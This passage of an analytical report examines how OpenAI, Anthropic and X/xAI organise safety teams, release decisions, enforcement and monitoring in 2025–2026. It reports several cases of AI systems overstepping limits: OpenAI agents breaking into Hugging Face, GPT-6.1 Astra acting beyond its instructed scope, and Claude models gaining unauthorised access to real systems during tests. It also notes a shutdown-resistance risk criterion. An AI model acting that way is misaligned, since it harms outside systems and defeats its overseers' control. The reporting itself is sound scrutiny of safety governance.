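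Mission Alignment seems too limited to count as Superalignment's successor, though some accounts treat it as one. Its stated aims included keeping AGI faithful to human intentions, but OpenAI had set it up to explain the company's goals to the public and its own staff, and a team of seven could not have replaced a research programme with a claim on a fifth of the company's computing power. Closing it probably did little to weaken checks on launches. OpenAI said other teams would do the work, much the same reason it had given in 2024. Microsoft's John Montgomery told the ethics and society team something similar before that team disappeared. The reason is believable for a small team whose members keep working on the same subject. It is harder to check for a large team, because outsiders can't see how much time the new managers allow for the old work. Kolter made a more modest claim than the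 company, saying that other teams were doing "some of" the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

### Safety moves under the research chief

Reports that OpenAI had already moved safety into research in March 2026 are hard to confirm, and the company does not seem to have announced such a move. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the July 2026 change as the second of its kind in less than two years but does not date the first. Superalignment ended 26 months before the July change, too early to be the first, so another change probably happened in between, and March would fit. This is an inference, however, and the press presented the July arrangement as new.

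On 10 July Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, was leaving, and quoted a staff memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Under the memo, the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who moved from vice-president of research and head of alignment to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems and reported to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Glaese reports to Chen.

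Jain was at least the third person to run Safety Systems in about two years. Lilian Weng left the post in 2024 and helped found another AI company. Heidecke, who had joined as a safety analyst in 2021, succeeded her. His work included the evaluations of dangerous capabilities that OpenAI uses to classify its models.

Chen gave two reasons. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and with far less time between releases, so it had more trouble coordinating its safety work than ever before. He also wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". The second reason is good as far as it goes, given how late most of the testers in Ren and colleagues' study came in.

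Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence, and less power to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. A newsletter, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, supported this point by noting that the safety teams reported to Glaese, who reported to Chen. It argued that this structure mattered more than the number of safety leaders who had left, by then five or six in two years.

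Chen's own memo partly supports the critics. He described the shorter release cycles as something safety staff had to cope with, though his division helps set them. If the safety teams need another three weeks to test a model, they must ask the person responsible for delivering it on time. Before July, such a disagreement might have reached the chief executive as a dispute between two departments. Now Glaese or Chen has to settle it first, and other executives may never hear of it.

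On the other hand, Glaese had led alignment, so the safety teams' new manager already knew something of their work. Her new title also names safety as her responsibility, whereas for Alexandr Wang at Meta it is one duty among many. It is too early to say how she will use the position. In August, Google announced that it was moving its responsibility team out of DeepMind, so two of the largest developers had moved such staff in opposite directions within a few weeks. Both companies said the change would help safety work influence their models.

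### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for areas such as biological risk and cyberattacks. The timing drew attention because the report came weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

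An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web added the statement to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) on 18 August and acknowledged that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

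Much of the dispute is over whether Preparedness is still a team. Both sides agree that specialists in each kind of danger now hold the responsibility, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved after about five months to study the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The spokesperson named no successor, only Jain, to whom the subject leaders report. A team with no head of its own, whose members work in different groups, exists mainly on paper. On this point the Financial Times seems closer to the substance, although "disbanded" wrongly suggests that the work also ended.

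Before its denial, OpenAI had not publicly named the executive this work reported to, so outsiders could not tell who was accountable for its judgments about catastrophic risk while those judgments were delaying its main product. The company has still named only Jain, not the subject leaders.

An obvious argument for the arrangement is that a specialist in hacking can work next to the engineers whose model might hack. The Next Web's main worry was that no single team has a full overview any more. OpenAI could answer that its own rules already give that job to a committee.

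### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, in the same weeks that it split up trust and safety. Staff rated each model's risk in several categories, and the highest rating became the model's overall rating. They rated models after training and again after engineers had added safeguards. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored high or critical with safeguards in place. Critical meant superhuman ability in an area or, for autonomy, the ability to resist attempts to shut the model down.

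Under the framework's current structure, introduced in its second version in April 2025, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The spokesperson listed the same three subjects in August, so the company has in effect given each category its own owner. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

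A decision then passes through several hands:

- Technical staff test the model and write up what it can do and how well the safeguards work.
- The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do.
- The chief executive, or someone he appoints, decides. He can reject the recommendation.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

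The advisory group can tell Altman that a model is not ready, but he can release it anyway. Kolter's committee can halt a release without his agreement. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made that authority one of the terms on which they accepted OpenAI's new corporate structure. None of the other firms described so far has a body outside its management with a comparable power that a public authority has asked it to keep. Whether the committee would use this power depends on what management reports to it and when.

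The move into research should affect the first stage most. The advisory group can consider only tests that have been run, and a research executive now controls the schedule on which Jain's staff run them. A tester who gets five days instead of the fifteen she wanted may still write an honest report, but it will contain fewer findings.

OpenAI has also repeatedly changed the people around the group. In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stopped being head of Preparedness and became, in his own description, an intern on a health care team. A spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a report from the newsletter Obsolete. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired the group. This made the empty post less worrying, since a committee with a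 steady chair can outlast the head of any one team.

Agarwal left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). It is not clear whether she still chaired the group, or who chairs it now. In the same month OpenAI lost its head of Safety Systems and moved its head of Preparedness to other work. Even if the rules stayed the same, most of the people publicly known to be responsible for applying them left or changed roles within about four weeks, while the company was preparing its most capable model for release. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year.

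### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The critics predicted that safety staff inside research would find it harder to stop a launch. Events in the following three months seem at first to contradict this.

In early August OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model's cyber abilities had reached the Critical level, Reuters reported that month. OpenAI later concluded that they had, and began a limited release in September with restrictions on the most dangerous uses. This broadly follows the framework. The Next Web, which pointed out that OpenAI had not said who made the August decision, was careful not to link it to the end of the old Preparedness team.

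OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its instructions allowed (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the model or shelved the launch.

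OpenAI gave up a release because of safety tests while it was preparing to go public. That costly decision is stronger evidence than anything in an organisation chart or anything Meta has offered about its delay of Muse.

But it does not show who had the power. Under the formal process, the Safety Advisory Group would have recommended against release and Altman would have agreed. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that this happened, and at least two other accounts are possible. Researchers under Chen might have judged the model defective and never sent it to the group, in which case its developers stopped the launch for ordinary engineering reasons. Or Altman might have decided for himself. He had plenty of reasons to, as the Hugging Face attack was still in the news and 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company on other matters.

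The reported fault also fits the framework awkwardly, because the three tracked categories cover what a model is able to do, while GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was that it acted without permission. Staff could have considered this in the review of safeguards, since a model that ignores its limits is harder to contain. In that case, the framework was flexible enough to handle a danger outside its categories. Otherwise, OpenAI made its most cautious known decision outside its main procedure for such decisions, and managers could also bypass that procedure to move faster.

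The shelving weakens the strong form of the objection, that nobody in the merged structure can stop a launch, but the weaker form still holds. Executives will act on an alarming enough finding wherever the testers sit. The Wall Street Journal does not report decisions about findings that are merely worrying or tests that nobody had time to run, and the reporting line matters more in those cases.

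### David Robinson's resignation

Just after the shelving became public, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, the Wall Street Journal reported on 2 October. The company said they had broken its rules on access to sensitive information and handled it outside the established procedure. Achiam, who had left in July, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that judging so damaging a step depended heavily on the kind of information involved, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. His point is fair, because careless handling of model secrets would justify dismissal at most firms, while dismissal for passing on a safety finding would frighten everyone who might have one. OpenAI's statement does not make clear which of these happened.

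The next day The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson was a senior member of Safety Systems, but outlets disagree about his job. Mint reported that he led the team, having been promoted to that post in 2024. This is almost certainly a mistake, because Heidecke held the post from 2024 and Jain took it over in July. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* gives his title as Safety Transparency Lead. Bloomberg, as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, said he led transparency work on the safety team. Robinson himself wrote that he "led the writing of the safety reports we published with each major launch".

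Sources also disagree about his role in the Preparedness Framework. 爱范儿 credits him with leading the drafting of the current version, while The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports only that he helped. Either way, he knew the procedure well. He joined OpenAI as head of policy planning and spent three and a half years there. He oversaw the reports for 12 frontier model launches, which gave him an unusually full view of what the company's testers found and how close to launch they found it.

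He wrote that OpenAI had grown by trial and error and relied on what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. The method works when a chatbot gives a rude answer, because the harm is small and quickly repaired. Robinson argued that it fails once models can act by themselves, and gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example. He praised his former colleagues as clever, hard-working and trying to make good choices, but thought the company, as it went from launch to launch, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

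Robinson proposed two changes, according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. AI companies should draw on safety expertise from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where engineers build in several layers of protection so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Before anyone builds much more capable systems, researchers also need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

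The comparison with nuclear power is useful but incomplete. Engineers can add a second pump to a reactor because they know what happens when the first one fails. Nobody knows this about a model that goes beyond its instructions in a way its testers did not expect, and a second safeguard may fail for the same reason as the first. Robinson's call for new science in effect acknowledges this. The other lesson from those industries, to plan slowly and carefully, needs no new science but conflicts directly with Chen's memo. Chen and Robinson agree that the pace of releases has strained safety work. Chen responded by moving the safety teams closer to the developers so that they could keep up, whereas Robinson's answer was to slow down.

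He blamed the culture and thought that particular rules or new laws would not be enough, so he would probably not expect much from another reorganisation. If everyone from the testers to the chief executive assumes that problems can be fixed after release, a safety team reporting directly to Altman would either share that assumption or lose most of its arguments with people who held it. He wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a different way of thinking, but that the company's pace of work had made this nearly impossible.

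爱范儿 quotes skeptical users who thought that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That would be reasonable to know, but holding shares can also discourage criticism, since an employee who still holds them loses money if his essay damages the company before it goes public. His shareholdings also have no bearing on whether OpenAI tests its models carefully enough.

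OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The obvious example was GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had shelved. Robinson resigned at about the time news of that decision came out, so he very likely knew of it, and he still thought the company was not careful enough.

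## Anthropic: usage enforcement and model safeguards in one organisation

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models and sells them through its own apps, a developer API and cloud companies. Its Safeguards organisation does most of the work against misuse that OpenAI divides among separate groups of filter engineers, model policy staff and investigators.

### Who is in Safeguards

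Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes an organisation of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They write the published usage policy, advise on training, test models, run the detection software and close accounts. This is close to the centralised model, except that the same organisation judges both users and the company's own product.

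Anthropic's job advertisements show that usage enforcement and model safeguards overlap. The *Software Engineer, Safeguards* role is labelled "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". The engineer builds abuse detection, studies user reports and passes patterns of abuse to researchers, who can then make the next model harder to misuse. Anthropic wants its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* to have a background in trust and safety or content operations and to test new models before launch. The analyst reports unexpected results and pushes for fixes, but the advertisement doesn't mention any power to delay a launch. At Google, the people who enforce rules on users work in a different division from those who approve models.

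A smaller Safeguards Research Team started in 2025 under Mrinank Sharma. Anthropic named nine other members and said they would work on jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules), automated red teaming, and ways to monitor misuse by people and misbehaviour by the model. They would work closely with the broader Safeguards organisation and learn quickly whether their ideas held up in a live product. It is unclear whether they formally belonged to that organisation. Anthropic announced the team on its alignment researchers' blog, which suggests they may have reported to a research manager.

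Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly who heads Safeguards or whom that person reports to, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team's budget depends on a product executive, a research executive or the chief executive. The division that houses Google's responsibility team, by contrast, is publicly known.

### Following spam through the process

Anthropic has described spam at more stages than any other misuse. One of its tools lets Claude operate programs on a computer, and a user could tell Claude to write to a thousand strangers and then start again from another address.

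Enforcement starts with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who submits anything to the company's products, including the customers of other businesses that build on Claude. Spam is hard to define because a shop's newsletter and a fraudster's mailing can contain the same sentences. They differ in whether the recipients agreed to receive them, how many recipients there are, and whether the sender is honest about their identity. A single request to a model seldom reveals any of this.

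Safeguards also asks outside specialists in areas such as terrorism, child safety and mental health to test the policy by putting difficult requests to the models. Some of their findings lead to measures other than a ban. Before the 2024 US election, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, helped the company identify when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic then added a banner that directed users to an authoritative source on voting.

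Safeguards staff then talk to the fine-tuning teams, who shape a model's behaviour late in training, about what Claude should and should not do. They can propose changes to the reward models, which score Claude's replies during training, or to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. Anthropic describes this as collaboration, and the fine-tuning teams appear to work outside Safeguards, so Safeguards has to persuade them, much as a T&S team elsewhere does. Training can also do little about spam, because a model that refused to write sales emails would be no use to honest customers who need them.

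Before a release, staff test the model on clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other Claude models grade the replies, and people check the grades. The human check matters because Microsoft's researchers found weaknesses in using one AI system to judge another. When staff tested the computer-use tool, they concluded that it could help people produce and distribute spam. Before the launch, engineers built new detection methods and gave staff the option to turn the tool off for an account that showed signs of misuse. This remedy is well chosen because the account holder loses the tool but can still use Claude for other tasks, such as writing a letter.

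After launch, classifiers, most of which are versions of Claude, monitor conversations for specific violations. If one detects a possible attempt to generate spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in narrow cases, stop the reply. The classifiers have to handle trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so they must use little computing power and rarely interfere with harmless requests.

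A spammer who asks for one polite email at a time would probably get past checks on individual interactions. Anthropic therefore also uses hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then examines the summaries together. Two hundred polite emails signed with twelve different names, for example, would look suspicious only as a group. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025), the company also set stricter enforcement thresholds for computer use.

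The company may then warn the user or close the account. It also tries to block fraudulent sign-ups, which probably matters more against spammers, who expect to lose accounts and open new ones. Enforcement is harder when a spammer uses a business customer's app that runs on Claude, because the account Anthropic can close is the business customer's, and closing it would also cut off all the app's honest users. Some of the engineers' monitoring covers these business customers and can either act automatically or refer the case to an analyst.

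Investigators look for what the classifiers missed. They compare an account's activity with normal patterns, check it against outside data, and watch social media, messaging services and hacker forums. Anthropic can use their findings to revise its rules. When it revised its policy in August 2025, it cited user feedback, product changes, regulation and its own enforcement priorities (Anthropic, 2025). One of the changes dealt with cybersecurity and AI agents. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports a further revision, effective 12 November 2026, that sorts the requirements into universal standards, high-risk uses and additional guidelines.

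Lessons from enforcement can also inform model training. In the invented firm, nobody was responsible for telling the people who trained the image generator what the network had learned about fake pictures. Anthropic includes that task in a job advertisement, though the advertisement doesn't show how often it happens or how often the researchers act on the information.

In this account, a test found a specific weakness in a tool that was about to launch, and engineers dealt with it without anyone having to decide whether spam is worse than fraud or malware. Safety teams probably set many of their priorities this way. A harm moves up the list when a new feature makes it easier to cause, monitoring shows a lot of it, or an outside expert finds a gap. The drawback is that a harm nobody has thought to test for stays near the bottom until a user complains.

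### What the harm framework can rank

Safeguards does have a common method for thinking about harms, the Unified Harm Framework. It covers five dimensions:

- physical, meaning bodily health and well-being
- psychological, meaning mental health and the ability to think clearly
- economic, meaning money and property
- societal, meaning communities, institutions and shared systems
- individual autonomy, meaning personal decisions and freedoms

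For each dimension, staff consider how likely a harm is, how large it is, whom it affects and how long it lasts. They also consider what causes it, how much the technology adds and whether anyone can feasibly prevent it. Anthropic calls the framework a "structured lens" and says it is not a formal grading system.

The table applies these factors to two very different harms. The entries are illustrative judgments, not Anthropic's.

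| Factor | Spam sent with the computer-use tool | A reply that makes a suicidal user worse |
|---|---|---|
| Main dimensions | Economic, societal | Physical, psychological |
| Likelihood | High, because spammers look for cheap tools | Low in any one conversation |
| Scale and people affected | Many strangers, most of them only annoyed | One person, already vulnerable |
| Duration | Minutes, unless a recipient loses money | Possibly permanent |
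| Cause | Easy to trace to the sender | Hard to separate from the user's other troubles |
| What the technology adds | Speed and volume | Depends on how far the user relies on Claude |
| Feasibility of prevention | Fairly good, for instance by disabling the tool | Harder, because a refusal can also hurt |

The framework helps staff compare similar harms without a formula. A spam run that reaches two million people is worse than one that reaches two hundred, if nothing else differs. It also helps them choose a safeguard. Blocking a spammer does little harm to honest users, but a chatbot that shuts down when someone mentions suicide may leave that person with nobody to talk to. Anthropic worked on such conversations with ThroughLine, a company that provides online crisis support, and passed what it learned to its training team so that Claude would not simply refuse to engage.

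Anthropic also considers excessive refusal a problem. It says it reduced unnecessary refusals by 45% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, while keeping strong safeguards against harmful content.

A manager with one spare engineer cannot use the framework to decide whether to assign her to spam or to suicidal users. Spam looks worse in the table on likelihood and scale, while a bad reply to a suicidal user looks worse on duration, and the framework gives no way to weigh a million annoyances against one death. Google's 2022 formula would have given an answer, but only after a reviewer had put numbers on both harms. Leaving the numbers out is more honest, but it leaves the final ranking to whoever assigns the engineers. It is therefore unfortunate that the head of Safeguards and that person's manager are not publicly known.

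Anthropic grades the most extreme risks more formally. It says its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 uses tiers to evaluate what models can do in cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It is easier to define tiers for a model's ability to help make a weapon than for the severity of a harmful conversation.

Investigators may also grade individual abusers. In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, according to a summary by Goargula AI News (2026). Anthropic classed 33% of these actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. According to the summary, the usual ways of scoring attackers, such as counting the techniques they use, may no longer show how dangerous they are when AI agents do much of the work. If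 so, ranking threats is difficult even in cybersecurity, which has been scoring them for longer than most of the field.

### What 1.45 million bans measure

Anthropic publishes its enforcement totals every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Items reported to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | – |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 |
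| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 |

The figures for 2024 come from Anthropic (2025), those for the first half of 2025 from a later edition, also Anthropic (2025), and those for the second half from Anthropic (2026). The latest total averages nearly 8,000 bans a day, so software must make or prepare most of the decisions.

The number of banned accounts does not show how many people broke the rules or how much harm they did. One spammer can lose hundreds of accounts in an afternoon, while a hacker who does far more damage may have only one. Anthropic does not break the total down by type of harm. The latest figure may also include more kinds of violation. The two earlier editions described bans for breaking Anthropic's Usage Policy, and the latest adds breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. This may be only a change of wording,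 but a broader count would explain some of the increase, as would growth in the number of users.

Better detection also raises the totals. Anthropic's reports to NCMEC rose eightfold from the first half of 2025 to the second. Anthropic described only hash-matching for the first half, but also mentioned classifiers for the second. The increase may reflect more abuse, but this is unclear without knowing how much the classifiers contributed.

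The appeals figures are also hard to interpret. About 3.3% of appeals in the latest period succeeded, as calculated by No AI Lockout, a user campaign against account bans. A low rate could mean that nearly all the bans were correct or that the reviews were superficial. The campaign favours the second explanation and complains that ordinary users can only submit a form and then hear nothing back. Many people whose accounts are wrongly banned probably never appeal. If only 1% of the 1.45 million bans were wrong, that would be 14,500 accounts, more than eight times the number Anthropic restored.

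The number of bans also leaves out much of what Safeguards does. It excludes steered replies, disabled tools and spam campaigns that never started because training made Claude less useful to spammers. It also excludes spammers who were not caught. A fall in bans could therefore mean that Safeguards is preventing more abuse or that it is missing more.

### Who decides on a release

Anthropic first published its safety framework for the worst dangers, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July 2026, sets out the decision roles.

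The company's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Other employees look for weaknesses in it. The report and their comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint some of the directors.

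The two executives cannot decide alone if the decision relies heavily on the argument that a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors already offer something similar. The board and the Trust must then approve the report themselves. The rule makes sense, because almost any developer can find a rival whose conduct seems to justify its own. But Amodei and the officer would probably be the ones to judge how heavily the decision relied on that argument.

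At OpenAI, a board committee can halt a release on its own authority, while Anthropic's board usually learns of a release decision only after the executives have made it. The Trust did gain some powers in April 2026, however. According to Anthropic (2026), it can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers.

Much also depends on the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant releases, ensures that safety work has enough resources and interprets the policy. Co-founder Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over from fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish in the policy's first major revision, according to AI Productivity. It is unclear whether Kaplan still holds the post. If he does, a leader of the company's research helps decide whether the results are safe to release, much as Alexandr Wang does at Meta. Anthropic gives staff a better way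 to bypass the officer, however. They can report breaches of the policy to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, or to a board member if the complaint is about the officer. Meta planned to include Wang among the recipients of every such report.

At least 200 employees also see the unredacted Risk Report. Until July, the policy entitled all staff with regular security clearance to see it, but Anthropic narrowed the group, citing sensitive material and the company's growth.

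The policy covers only catastrophic risks, not spam or conversations about suicide, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have named anyone who can stop a launch because of those other problems. A Safeguards analyst who finds that a new model handles suicidal users worse than the last one can raise the problem and propose a fix, but the published procedure includes no way for the analyst to escalate it to Amodei or the board.

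The US government can also affect a release. According to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026), the Trump administration declared Anthropic's most advanced models a security risk in June 2026 and banned access for all users outside the United States, and Anthropic halted access to a powerful model.

### The change to the commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. However, an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until it could put the required safeguards in place.

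On 24 February, Anthropic replaced the promise with two narrower ones. Both concern only "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It will stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them before going ahead.

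In the remaining case, a less careful competitor is close behind, and Anthropic has not promised to wait. The company gives this case as its reason for the change, arguing that a developer that paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic now publicly supports a coordinated slowdown, which would address the problem directly. But every leading developer can make the same argument about the others. The old promise gave a safety employee a rule to cite. Under the new one, she would have to show that the company has a clear lead, and executives have better information about that and a strong interest in the answer. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, which is worth having, but only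 the people in charge can use that freedom.

### Staff moves before and after the test incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. An outside company's test environment had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. A month later, Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and said that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work.

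Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered the transfer and the incidents together, but the transfer began earlier, in April, as Fortune (2026) also noted. Anthropic's security staff had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and they led an effort that took priority over other work, including research. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic has not described a comparable transfer since the incidents.

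The April effort is the best evidence that a protective team at Anthropic can override the people who build products. But that team was security, which guards the company's own systems and models. There is no similar example of Safeguards stopping product work to deal with fraud or harm to users. Security's argument was also easier for executives to accept, because a stolen model would hurt the company itself.

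In the same month, Anthropic began a roughly month-long freeze on changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the scored tasks on which a model practises. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and the developers responsible had to repair them and have them recertified before using them in training. This gave reviewers a veto over part of development. Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its monitoring software as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

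After the July incidents, the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. Axios pointed out that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. In its account, the company did not link these pauses to the conditions in the RSP. Managers seem to have been reacting to events rather than following the formal procedure.

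Critics in Congress focused on the delay in finding the incidents. A letter published by Rep. Casar's office said the earliest took place in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the letter argued that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic largely concedes the point. It had moved a large number of people into security, but it wrote that its spring security work had missed evaluations, where the failure happened, and especially those run by third parties. It also wrote that it had generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

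### Mrinank Sharma's resignation and other criticism

Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026, two weeks before the company changed its commitment to pause. He had joined in August 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He posted his letter to colleagues on X, where it drew more than a million views. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not only from AI or biological weapons.

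The American Bazaar took the letter to hint that Anthropic's practice did not match its public statements. Sharma wrote that he had often seen colleagues struggle to "truly let our values govern our actions", and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not name a launch, a refused request or a manager, so the letter does not show whether Safeguards lost any particular argument. The timing suggests a link to the February change to the RSP, but Sharma did not make one.

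Headlines also overstated his role. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* is an example, although the article itself says that he led the safeguards research team. That team, which lost its head when he left, studied new defences, including some against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He did not lead the policy, enforcement and detection staff.

In September, another employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His complaint is about the whole industry's pace, so moving Safeguards to a different manager would not address it.

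The criticism in June 2026 had more to do with Safeguards' daily work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, and an executive in charge of product management told Fortune that the company felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". One guardrail quietly downgraded certain requests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed this only in a 319-page safety document, and that AI researchers protested when they found out. The company changed course within days.

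An abuser who sees a refusal knows to reword the request, but may not notice a deliberately weakened answer. However, an honest researcher cannot notice it either, and may rely on it. A banned user can appeal, while a user who was silently given a weaker answer has no decision to contest and would not be counted in Anthropic's published enforcement totals.

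## X and xAI: an image generator and the network that spreads its output

At Anthropic, one organisation judges both what users do and what Claude produces, while at X and xAI, two companies under Elon Musk, separate teams did those jobs and had little contact. X is the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk bought in October 2022. xAI, which he founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok, whose account on X answers people who mention it. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking that account to undress people in other users' photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

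### Two bosses and three managers

Ella Irwin, X's head of trust and safety, resigned in June 2023. That summer, X put the team under both Musk and the chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, according to Dang's Reuters report, *X reorganizes trust and safety team under Musk, CEO Yaccarino*. Three managers took different parts of its work, including law-enforcement operations and disrupting threats. Product and engineering reported to Musk, and Yaccarino ran everything else, from legal to sales.

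Musk and Yaccarino each had a reasonable claim on the team. Yaccarino came from advertising, and advertisers dislike appearing beside hateful posts. Musk oversaw the engineers, who build detection software. But nobody below the two of them could speak for the whole function, and a manager who wanted a new filter needed engineers from Musk's side of the company. Broersma's *Musk, Yaccarino To Jointly Oversee X Trust and Safety* notes that critics already blamed Musk, a self-described "free speech absolutist", for looser moderation. If the two disagreed, Musk would presumably win because he owned the company.

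Yaccarino left in July 2025, and it is unclear who has overseen trust and safety since. That November, The Information reported that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, according to Gold's CNN report *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*. Staff at X were worried about Grok's image generator at the time.

### One owner, two companies

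X and xAI came under a single holding company on 28 March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became that company's parent on 2 February 2026. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report of an investigation under Canada's privacy law, gives these dates and states that the internal structures of X and xAI did not change.

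The merger gave xAI a network with hundreds of millions of users but apparently did not combine the two companies' safety work. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people who said X's safety staff had trouble working out which xAI team to contact with concerns. Gold's sources at both companies said X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted publicly.

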